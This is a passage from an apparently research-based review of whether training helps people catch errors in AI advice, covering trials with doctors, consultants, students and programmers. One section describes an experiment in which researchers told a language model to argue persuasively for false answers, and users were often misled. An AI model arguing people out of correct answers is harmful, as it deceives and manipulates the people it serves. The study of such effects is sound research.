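A larger trial directly tested how well students review AI advice, but its results have not yet been posted. In *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026), researchers randomly assigned the classes of 480 vocational students in Chongqing, China, to use AI with or without a five-step procedure for weighing up a decision. The students worked on career decisions in four weekly 45-minute sessions, then all judged the same ten pieces of AI advice. Some of the advice was correct, and the rest contained factual errors, overlooked a constraint, conflicted with the person's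 values or lacked necessary information.

This test can detect both overreliance and underreliance, but the lessons are more about decision-making than how AI works. Xiong registered the trial only after it had finished, so readers can be less sure the researchers chose the main outcomes in advance. More students also dropped out of the AI-only classes, where 17 of 120 missed the advice test, compared with 6 of the 120 who had also learned the procedure.

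### Learning where a particular model fails

A general warning leaves people to work out which answers to doubt. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) studied a more specific lesson, which describes the kinds of question that one model tends to get wrong. Their 20 participants, mainly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, decided whether they would use the AI for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses and repeated the task with the same questions.

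Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail. The average improvement was large, but there was no comparison group, so some of it may have come from thinking about the same questions a second time. The results also varied by subject. On questions about global facts, accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87%, while on moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%. People who learn that a model is bad at one kind of problem still have to recognise that kind of problem, and Stringham and colleagues think that people sometimes applied a description to questions it didn't fit.

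Mozannar and colleagues tried this approach in 2023, but it did not improve people's accuracy on such questions when they had a language model's help. Stringham and colleagues used the same questions and descriptions of the model's weaknesses, but measured something else. They point out that a person may correctly expect the AI to be wrong and have no better answer, as seems to have happened with the Estonian puzzles. Whether this matters depends on the workplace. A junior employee who can't correct a doubtful answer can still usefully flag it for an expert, but a doctor working alone at night needs to find the right answer.

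Such lessons also go out of date. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school maths problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. If a newer model makes fewer errors and they are scattered over many kinds of problem, a short list of weak spots will cover a smaller share of them. An employer would also have to rewrite the list whenever the model changed.

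### Trained doctors and planted errors

The longest course in any of these studies lasted 20 hours. It covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed the course. The tests ran from June to August 2025. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations along with the usual medical resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

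According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their final diagnosis and the next steps they proposed. The graders did not know which group each doctor was in. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. For the final diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points.

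The effect on the doctors who were misled may have been larger. Three of the six cases had no planted errors, so if the groups did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the other three. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

The trial shows that doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training helped, because every doctor in the trial had received it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points to these errors, or they might have lost 30, in which case the training would have been valuable.

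In a reply in the journal *NEJM AI*, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection, that wrong information from any source has this effect. A doctor who hears a wrong diagnosis from a respected colleague may also be misled. Qazi and colleagues compared wrong AI advice with correct AI advice, and no group received the same wrong suggestion from a person or a textbook, so their result can't show that doctors deferred to the advice because it came from a machine. The scores alone also don't show whether doctors failed to look for other evidence or looked and misread it, as some of the Berlin students did.

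If this objection is right and doctors are susceptible to any plausible suggestion, lessons on how language models work address only a small part of the problem. A course may do more by having doctors practice testing suggestions against the details of the case. The planted errors would still be just as dangerous to patients, especially if doctors consult chatbots far more often than colleagues.

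Unlike the Pakistani trial, the randomised trial in Teng, Tan and colleagues' *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (2026) included a group that received no AI explanations. Among its 111 inexperienced medical students, misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanations. After misleading explanations, the students' confidence also didn't reliably indicate whether they were right. This shows that bad advice can leave novices worse off than no advice, but it doesn't answer Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, because all of the explanations came from AI.

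A companion trial in Pakistan doesn't show whether AI training works, because again all the doctors had received it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that, among 58 doctors completing the same kind of cases, those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The paper concludes that this underscores a critical need for AI education, but the difference measures the value of having the model. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, which suggests that they rejected or overlooked some of its correct advice.

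A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, has the same gap. It tested the effect of adding a prompt to think, and all 72 doctors in the trial had already received AI training.

### Workshops that measure confidence

Many organisations will never run a trial with planted errors, and will instead ask participants whether they feel better prepared. *Beyond the Black Box* (Stephenson, Daum and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-minute workshop for doctors training in internal medicine at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. The doctors put a fictional patient's case to a chatbot of their choice and compared the answers in small groups. They then learned to check an answer by rephrasing the question to see whether the answer holds up, comparing it with guidelines or published research, and considering whether it suits the individual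 patient.

After a workshop on AI, the share of responding doctors who were confident that they could critically appraise AI output rose from 60.4% to 79.5%. The share concerned about inaccurate AI predictions also rose, from 69.8% to 88.6%. The workshop did not test whether the doctors could tell a right recommendation from a wrong one.

Even the rise in confidence is uncertain. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not match each doctor's answers before and after. Fifty-three doctors filled in the first survey and 44 the second. If the nine missing doctors had all lacked confidence, the confident share would have risen from 60% to 73% without anyone becoming more confident. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys can't establish a causal effect or show whether clinical practice changed.

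Other studies give reasons not to use such ratings in place of a test. The Estonian students who had read the full text felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely, but they rejected more of its right answers. The French pupils' reported views and knowledge of AI did not predict how they handled the chatbot or how well they scored, and neither did their general awareness of their own thinking. Confidence could even do harm if it leads a doctor to skip the guideline and rely on a quick reading.

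Over the months of the course, Stephenson and colleagues found it harder to come up with cases that clearly showed AI's limits, because OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool they used in the discussion, seemed to give more consistent answers that followed guidelines more closely. They recommend updating the cases regularly and choosing decisions with finely balanced risks and benefits. Such decisions can show doctors that AI answers vary, but they are less suitable for testing whether a doctor can catch an error, because they may have no single right answer.

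## Does learning to use AI well make people check it less?

Training people to use AI may get them better output but make them less inclined to look for errors in it. An experiment with management consultants seems to show this. Those who had a short training session did the best work on tasks the AI was good at, but made the most mistakes on tasks it was bad at.

The result is weak evidence that the training made people careless, but fairly good evidence that it did not protect them.

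### The consulting experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports on an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in May and June 2023. Everyone first did a task without AI to measure their starting ability. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do a similar task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to use it. BCG counted participation toward bonuses and told supervisors which consultants finished in the top 20%, so the consultants had good reason to try.

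About half of the participants invented a shoe for a neglected market and completed 18 tasks related to it, including writing slogans and a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 did this well from simple prompts. The other half recommended which of a fictitious company's three brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interviews with company staff. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed how its data should be interpreted. The researchers had designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong on a first attempt.

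| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product task: average quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Business case: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Business case: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Business case: how coherent and persuasive the answer was, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the product task, people who used GPT-4 alone scored 1.31 points above the control group's average of 4.37, and those who also received the overview scored 1.48 points above it. The 0.17-point difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

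*How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account, reports that consultants tended to do better on this task when they left GPT-4's draft alone. Each 10% departure from the draft was associated with a drop of about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking. Editing may not explain the whole drop, because weaker consultants may have edited more. Still, an employer who tested a course only on tasks like this one might conclude that people should revise AI output less.

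That habit would have hurt them on the business case, where the draft was wrong. Skill gave only limited protection. Candelon and colleagues report that consultants who had done best on the first task still performed 17% worse on the business case with GPT-4 than without it.

### What the overview contained

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the training a prompt-engineering overview, with videos and documents that showed how to use GPT-4 effectively. According to BCG, the consultants spent about 30 minutes hearing about good practice, seeing it applied to an example, and then trying GPT-4 on the task they had just finished without it.

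Those about to do the business case also learned about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 to solve problems. They saw an example of its reasoning going wrong, and the trainers cautioned them against relying on it heavily for such tasks.

Because the session mixed tool-use training with awareness teaching, the experiment can't show what lessons in prompting do on their own. It does show that a warning can have little effect, since 40% of these consultants still recommended the wrong brand after the trainers had told them that GPT-4 was unreliable at this kind of work.

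The practice at the end of the training may even have undermined the warning. The practice case was about the same company as the real task and had the same form, except that its question was about sales channels instead of brands. If GPT-4 solved it, the consultants finished their training by watching GPT-4 succeed at a problem much like the one they were about to get.

### Did the training make people careless?

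Of the 125 consultants who had the overview, 50 got the business case wrong, compared with 35 of the 119 who had GPT-4 alone. At the second group's error rate, about 37 of the 125 would have been wrong, so the apparent harm is about 13 extra wrong answers. If the overview made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8 times in 100 (p = 0.082), which is above the usual research threshold of 5 in 100.

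A rough calculation from these numbers gives a margin of error from a loss of about 22 percentage points to a gain of about one. So the overview may have done no harm, but it is unlikely to have helped much.

The experiment also included only one such case, a limitation Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge. A consultant who misses a clue in interview notes might easily notice a faulty calculation. Because GPT-4 tended to be wrong on this case, the experiment provides no false alarm rate, so d′ can't be calculated. Even the catch rate is approximate, because a consultant could reach the right answer by prompting GPT-4 to reason more carefully, without spotting a mistake.

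The time people took is better evidence that the overview changed how they worked. Consultants with GPT-4 spent 18% less time on the case than those without AI, and consultants who also had the overview spent 30% less. The difference between the two AI groups is unlikely to be due to chance, and it becomes clearer after adjusting for how long each person had taken on the earlier case. The firm doesn't reward people for finishing before a deadline, so the consultants had no financial reason to hurry.

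On the product task, the overview group took slightly longer than the group with GPT-4 alone to reach the last question, though that difference could be chance, so the overview doesn't seem to have made people faster at everything. On the business case, the overview group may have finished sooner because they spent less time reading the interviews, which contained the clue. But they may also have got their answers sooner because they had just practised prompting, and the total time can't distinguish between these explanations.

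Candelon and colleagues raise the possibility that the training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. Better prompts may also have produced better arguments for the wrong brand. Many participants told the researchers informally that they found GPT-4's reasoning very convincing.

*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, is more definite and calls over-reliance "the mechanism of failure". Over-reliance reasonably explains why consultants with GPT-4 did worse than those without it, since most people could solve the case on their own. It doesn't explain why the trained group did worse than the untrained one, if that difference is real.

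The answers written with GPT-4 would also have been harder for a manager to review. The graders who scored answers for coherence and persuasiveness did not know which brand was right. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without it, after statistical adjustment. That puts their wrong answers at about 7 out of 10, above the average of about 6 for correct answers written without GPT-4. A manager who judged these recommendations by how well they were argued would tend to prefer the wrong ones. Compared with GPT-4 alone, the overview made answers clearly more persuasive only among consultants who chose the right brand.

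The experiment used GPT-4 from April 2023, which is long outdated. A current model might well solve the case, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often consultants go wrong with AI today. The experiment is still useful evidence of what people do when a tool that is good at similar tasks gives them a wrong answer.

### Confidence and checking

If training does make people check less, greater confidence in the AI is a plausible reason. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. They reported thinking critically in 59% of the 936 AI-assisted tasks they described. They were less likely to report it when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they had more confidence in their own.

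The survey question about respondents' own ability asked how confident they were that they could do the task without AI. A course on prompting would not obviously raise that confidence, but it could easily raise confidence in the AI. Teaching people more about the work might have the opposite effect. So the survey gives some reason to expect training in AI use to reduce checking and training in the subject to increase it.

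The survey by Lee and colleagues can't show how training affects checking, because they did not analyse training as a factor. It is also unclear whether confidence in AI causes people to check less. Someone who has checked an AI's summaries for months and found nothing wrong will probably have more confidence in it and check less, but that confidence comes from the earlier checking. The researchers also did not test whether the outputs were right, so the survey can't show whether people checked too little.

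"Critical thinking" is also broader than review, since participants used it for setting goals and rewording prompts as well as for checking answers. In their written comments, 114 of the 319 described comparing AI output with outside sources, and 23 described checking the references it gave. These are self-reports, and the pilots who "remembered" cues that had never been there show how unreliable self-reports can be. Some participants also gave reasons for not thinking critically that have little to do with confidence, such as time pressure or not seeing it as part of their job.

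A second piece of correlational evidence comes from *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, a study by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues cited in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026). Participants solved logic problems with ChatGPT and estimated how well they had done. Those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that knowing more about AI makes people more careful, since someone who overestimates how many answers are right has less reason to recheck them.

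But the researchers did not assign anyone to learn more about AI, and people who already know a lot about it may differ from others in many ways, including how confident they are in general. Misjudging a total score also doesn't mean missing a particular error, since a person can greatly overestimate how many of twenty answers are right and still notice that the seventh makes no sense.

Researchers often measure AI literacy by asking people to rate their own knowledge. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, report that these self-ratings do not match the results of objective tests. If a high literacy score partly reflects a habit of rating oneself highly, that would help explain why the same people also overrate their results when working with AI.

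The French school workshop on questioning a chatbot supports the same conclusion. Pupils who had attended it asked far more follow-up questions, but Clerc and colleagues found no clear change in any single self-rating between questionnaires from before and after the workshop. Self-ratings can apparently stay the same while behaviour differs, so a link between self-rated literacy and overconfidence is a poor guide to what a course would do.

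### Doctors who gained from AI after training

The case for training rests mainly on the Pakistani trial in which 58 doctors diagnosed written cases after a 20-hour course in prompting AI and evaluating its output. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an adjusted benefit of 27.5 percentage points from having GPT-4o, with a margin of error from 22.8 to 32.2.

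These doctors spent about ten minutes on each case with or without GPT-4o. They did more than copy its answers. LUMS, the university in Lahore whose researchers led the study, reports that doctors outperformed the model in 31% of cases. Ihsan Qazi, the lead researcher, said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed.

A 2024 US trial by Goh and colleagues had a much less encouraging result. The researchers gave half of the 50 doctors access to GPT-4 for complex written cases, but no comparable course. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a margin of error from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

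| | Pakistani trial | US trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without the model | 42.6% | 74% |
| Doctors with the model | 71.4% | 76% |
| Adjusted gain from access | 27.5 points | 2 points |
| Lead of the model alone over doctors using it | 11.5 points | about 16 points |

The course might explain the difference between the two trials. In Pakistan, doctors with GPT-4o closed about 70% of the gap between the model alone and doctors without it. In the US trial, they closed only about an eighth. Goh and colleagues suggested that the US doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Training could help with both problems.

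But the trials differ in too many other ways. They used different versions of the model and involved doctors in different countries. The Pakistani doctors scored much lower without AI, so they had more to gain from it. Doctors who find a case hard may also be more willing to take advice, whether or not they have taken a course. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that nobody tested the explanations for the US result.

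Even if the course explains the difference, the scores mostly reflect how well doctors used a model that was usually better than they were, so accepting more of its advice would raise their scores. This doesn't establish how they would do when the advice is wrong. Doctors with the same kind of training scored 14 points lower when researchers planted errors in the model's recommendations.

Training can raise average results while lowering the share of AI errors that people catch. Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases, people who reject its wrong advice find the right answer themselves, and training makes people more likely to accept its suggestions.

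| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 90 (70%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 69 of 100 |
| After training | 81 of 90 (90%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 85 of 100 |

People make 16 more correct decisions after the training, although they catch a third fewer of the system's errors. They also get better at telling good advice from bad, with d′ rising from 0.78 to 1.03, because they reject far less good advice. A catch rate can therefore fall even when people have become better judges, if they have also become less suspicious.

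Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm its errors do. If the system were right only half the time, the same training would keep the number of correct decisions at 65 out of 100, but people would accept more of the system's errors.

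## Does practice on known errors, with feedback, work better than instruction?

A general warning gives people the same reason to doubt every output. Feedback on individual outputs shows them which answers were wrong, so they can look for what those answers have in common.

Practice with feedback doesn't always work. A reviewer may learn only how often the AI is wrong, and then trust all of its answers a little more or a little less. Success seems to depend largely on whether the reviewer can see any difference between right and wrong outputs.

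In the Berlin simulator experiments, students who had experienced failures of an automated aid checked it more than students who had only been warned. Experiments with newer AI systems mostly compare feedback with no feedback, or the same people before and after feedback, so they allow only an indirect comparison with instruction.

### Learning which answers to doubt

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether 200 people could learn to spot an AI system's mistakes from a clear clue, its confidence. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer, judged whether the answer was right, and learned immediately whether their judgement was correct. Both colours always had the same number of dots, so people could improve only by learning how the AI's confidence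 related to its accuracy.

The AI was right half the time. In the standard version, it was usually right when it reported high confidence. In other versions, the researchers made it overconfident or underconfident, or reversed its confidence so that high confidence was a sign of a mistake.

| | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: wrong answers caught | 52% | 82% |
| Standard: right answers rejected | 28% | 10% |
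| Standard: d′, calculated from these rates | 0.63 | 2.20 |
| Reversed: wrong answers caught | 32% | 65% |
| Reversed: right answers rejected | 49% | 27% |
| Reversed: d′, calculated from these rates | −0.44 | 1.00 |

People caught more errors and also rejected fewer right answers, so greater suspicion alone can't explain the improvement. They caught only 38% of the overconfident AI's mistakes at first, but 81% by the end.

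Li and Steyvers explain this with a model of how people turn the AI's reported confidence, c, into their own estimate, v, of the chance that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much attention they pay to its confidence. After each trial, the person compares v with what happened (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and adjusts b and w in proportion to the difference. The adjustment to w is also multiplied by log(c / (1 − c)), which is zero when the AI is 50% confident.

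At the start, a typical participant believed the AI was about 89% likely to be right when it reported 90% confidence, and about 65% likely when it reported 50%. In this model, an error at 90% teaches the person to trust the AI less and to give less weight to its reported confidence, while an error at 50% lowers only general trust. People in the model learn to tell right outputs from wrong ones only when the outputs contain a clue, and mistakes that look like the other outputs just make them more suspicious.

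Some people didn't learn even when the clue was clear. In the reversed version, 44% of participants were still no more than 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in the other versions. These participants had stopped treating high confidence as a sign that an answer was right, but hadn't worked out that it suggested the answer was wrong.

The task was far easier than most reviewing. Someone who interpreted the confidence scores perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, and participants got feedback within seconds. By contrast, someone checking a contract summary has no single number that separates good summaries from bad ones.

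### Learning how far to trust the source

When people can't see which answers are wrong, feedback seems mainly to teach them about the AI's track record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor. The advisor was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, true or false. The advisor's first four answers gave it a good or bad record, and the researchers measured whether it changed people's minds on the fifth question.

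In the third of their four experiments, 203 students talked to the model, and the researchers randomly chose which students would learn the correct answer after each conversation. The last question was one that the student had answered correctly and very confidently, and the model always argued against that answer.

| Model's record on the first four questions | Students it misled, with feedback | Students it misled, without feedback |
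|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's track record made no significant difference. With feedback, students learned to resist a model that had been wrong, but those who had seen it be right four times were very likely to abandon a correct answer. Relying on a track record is sensible, but it leaves people exposed when a reliable system makes a mistake. Feedback had a similar effect on other students who saw only a one-line hint from the AI, with no argument. This suggests that students were learning more about the source's reliability than about its arguments.

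The first experiment gave 123 students feedback and ended with a question they were unsure about. On that question, the model argued for the right answer about half the time. Students adopted its answer in 82% of cases when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that could be due to chance. After four rounds of feedback, they still could not tell its good arguments from its bad ones. When the model had been wrong four times in a row, it still persuaded 61% of students. In a second experiment, without feedback, it persuaded 89% after four wrong answers and 90% after four right ones.

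The instructions for these conversations warned students that the advisor might sometimes be wrong and asked them to think critically. The warning alone didn't lead them to rely less on the bad advisor than on the good one. In the third experiment, students without feedback resisted the model's false answers more than its true ones on the early questions, where they were confident of their own answers. But this didn't make them warier of the model on the last question, perhaps because no one had confirmed that it had been wrong.

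The fourth experiment compared the model with human advisors. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with a human 65% of the time. This is relevant to the objection that wrong information from any source would have misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial. The source does seem to matter, but the model also wrote much longer messages and used more mathematics, so people may have agreed with it more often because its arguments were better, not because it was a machine.

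Jones and colleagues didn't pay participants for being right, and their model was trying to persuade people, unlike an ordinary assistant that makes a mistake. The experiments still illustrate a common problem, because feedback at work is usually worse than it was here. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they can't spot its mistakes. Financial or career advice may take years to prove wrong, and even then the bad outcome may have other causes. On some questions, nobody ever finds out whether the advice was right. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI advised people on whether someone was over or under 21. Nobody told them who was right, and as a group they did not learn over time either.

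Feedback may also have no visible effect on what people think of the AI. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI advice on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each of 30 answers, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The estimate did not change in 67.3% of cases. People were more likely to change it when the result was further from what they had expected.

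People did not necessarily ignore two-thirds of the feedback. Someone who already thinks an AI is usually right has little reason to revise that opinion after one more right answer, and rounding to the nearest ten may hide a slight change of mind. But a trainer can't assume that someone who has seen a result has learned from it.

### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers can get feedback sooner than most people by running the code. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how programmers review code that runs and passes its tests but is still wrong.

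Thirty-six programmers each used an AI coding agent on six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. They could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Each solution had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, and the instructions said these checks covered only basic functionality. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one that failed the checks, and one that passed them despite a defect. After the first round, the programmers saw how their three solutions had done.

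In one task, the agent wrote code to calculate a customer's balance from charges, refunds and cancellations, but the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the defect. But a programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance where it should have been zero.

| Silent-defect tasks in which the programmer... | Round 1 | Round 2 |
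|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Tested something relevant to the requirements | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed the defect | 27.8% | 51.4% |

The share of defects that programmers fixed nearly doubled, from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but their checking worked better. In the first round, they produced evidence of the defect in 15 tasks and recognised the defect in 11 of them. In the second, they produced evidence in 20 tasks and recognised the defect in 19. The increases in recognising and fixing defects are unlikely to be due to chance, but the increases in relevant testing and in revealing evidence could be.

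This is encouraging for error practice, because nearly everyone was already checking the code, so advice to "check the code" would have changed little. Many just ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to check its own work, which gave them no independent reason to think the code was right.

However, every programmer saw their results, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the feedback. Some of it may have come from practice with the tasks and the software. One participant said failing a task in the first round made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. People who expect traps may also waste time checking sound code, but these figures don't measure that time. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with programmers fixing the defect 75% of the time in the billing task and 8% in another.

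The feedback didn't make the programmers' confidence a better guide to whether their work was correct. They rated their confidence on 43 of the silent-defect tasks they failed, and on 34 of those (79%) they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed after they saw their results, from 4.17 to 4.09.

Programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Among the 16 who caught one silent defect and missed the other, the average rating was 0.93 points higher for the task in which they caught the defect. Tasks in which programmers fixed the defect also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

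Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at how well programmers caught silent defects after a visible failure. Programmers fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct solution came in between. A failure may therefore make people more careful only until the next success. However, just six people had the correct solution in between, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Across all task orders, programmers were no better at catching silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

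Even after 20 correct diagnoses, the Berlin students who had received a wrong one early on were still checking well. Their results may differ from the programmers' because the students had already seen the kind of failure used in the test. The programmers' visible failures came with failed checks and a comment pointing to the problem, so the programmers practiced repairing a known fault but not finding a hidden one.

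Programming knowledge predicted who fixed silent defects, but experience with AI agents did not. Beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Planted bugs in a programming course

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied error practice in a first-year course at the University of Auckland. It analysed 2,636 sessions in which 917 students wrote prompts for an AI assistant and had to end up with working C code. The assistant could solve the tasks once a student had described them well, which normally gives students little reason to read its code. So whenever the assistant produced a correct program, the software tried to replace it with a version containing a small, realistic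 bug.

The students knew that the assistant was likely to make mistakes. When they ran the code, hidden tests showed them which cases failed, but not whether their own prompt or a planted bug had caused the failure. Even so, they edited the code themselves more often after a planted bug, and their next attempt succeeded more often. When the prompt was at fault, they more often rewrote it to clarify the task or add a missing case.

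Students said afterwards that they had got useful practice in reading and debugging code and had become more careful about checking it. These comments don't show that they became better reviewers. The tests also told students that something was wrong, so they practised finding and fixing a bug but not the first step of review, deciding whether the code is sound. To practise that step, they would have to judge the code before seeing any test results, and some of the programs would have to be correct.

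### Why the attempt matters

People may not learn much from simply reading the right answer after each output. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) explains this by proposing that people learn to judge claims mainly by checking the evidence themselves and then reading a correct explanation from a source other than the AI. Checking counts even if the person reaches the wrong answer, but copying a correct answer does not.

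Suppose an AI assistant says there isn't enough evidence that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, because the only trial involved trained athletes. Someone who copies this verdict may remember something about the drink, but comparing the people in the trial with the people in the claim can teach them a rule that also applies to claims about medicines or reading apps.

The theory also explains why a warning might wear off. Trattner assumes that people combine what they have heard about an assistant with what they have seen:

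perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + outputs seen to be right) / (κ + outputs seen)

The number κ is how many observed outputs a trainer's statement about accuracy counts for in people's estimates. If a trainer says an assistant is right 80% of the time and κ is 10, a person who then sees 30 correct outputs in a row will believe it is 95% reliable. As that estimate rises, the person checks less and so learns less. Seeing real errors keeps people doubtful enough to check, and if they can't complete a task without checking, they will check even without doubt.

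Trattner simulated this process, including a test 90 days after practice. Simulated learners checked 16% of claims when the assistant was described as always right. They checked 40% if they had been told it made errors but never saw one, 57% if it did make errors, and 100% if the task required checking. On the later test, these three groups were about 2.4, 3.6 and 5.8 percentage points more accurate than the first group. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about real people. Trattner has proposed an experiment to test the theory, including its prediction that telling people about errors adds nothing when the task already requires checking.

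The proposed test would also distinguish learning from greater caution. In the simulation, greater caution alone lowered accuracy by 9.8 points on claims people should have accepted and raised it by 4.3 points on claims they should have rejected or left undecided.

### Finding the failures to teach

To design practice on errors, a trainer has to know which errors to include. The trainer could collect a model's mistakes and look for patterns, so that learners don't have to discover them case by case. Stringham and colleagues asked whether such patterns exist, whether software can find them, and whether people can learn them.

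They judge a pattern by its coverage and its error ratio. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that do. A good pattern scores high on both. "Complex problem solving" might cover most errors but also include many correct answers, while a very narrow pattern might have a high error ratio but cover few errors.

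Stringham and colleagues counted a subject as a weak spot if the model gave at least one wrong answer for every two right ones, an error ratio of 0.5. On health questions, two subjects met this threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, and together they covered 36.7% of its errors. Remembering both subjects would not help a reviewer find the other 63%. In a subject that only just met the threshold, rejecting every answer would discard two right answers for each wrong one, so the reviewer would still have to check them.

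Software had mixed success finding the known patterns. The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and ask what they had in common. Its descriptions averaged between 2.9 and 4.5 on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), depending on the model and subject. Descriptions that scored 3 often left out important details. The method that Mozannar and colleagues had used in their unsuccessful lessons never averaged above 3.25.

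Poor descriptions may be one reason why those lessons didn't raise people's accuracy. When Stringham and colleagues taught the same descriptions, participants without graduate training in computer science became 20 percentage points better at predicting the model's failures, compared with 11 points for the others. This suggests that these lessons help most when people know little about language models.

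### How long it lasts and how far it transfers

There is little evidence about how long people keep what they learn from error practice. The dots experiment took about nine minutes, and Jones and colleagues and Dissanayake and colleagues tested people in the same session as the feedback. The most hopeful evidence comes from outside AI. Trattner cites school lessons and a podcast that taught people rules for judging claims about medical treatments, and both still helped a year later. The benefits of several other kinds of training against misinformation faded within weeks or months.

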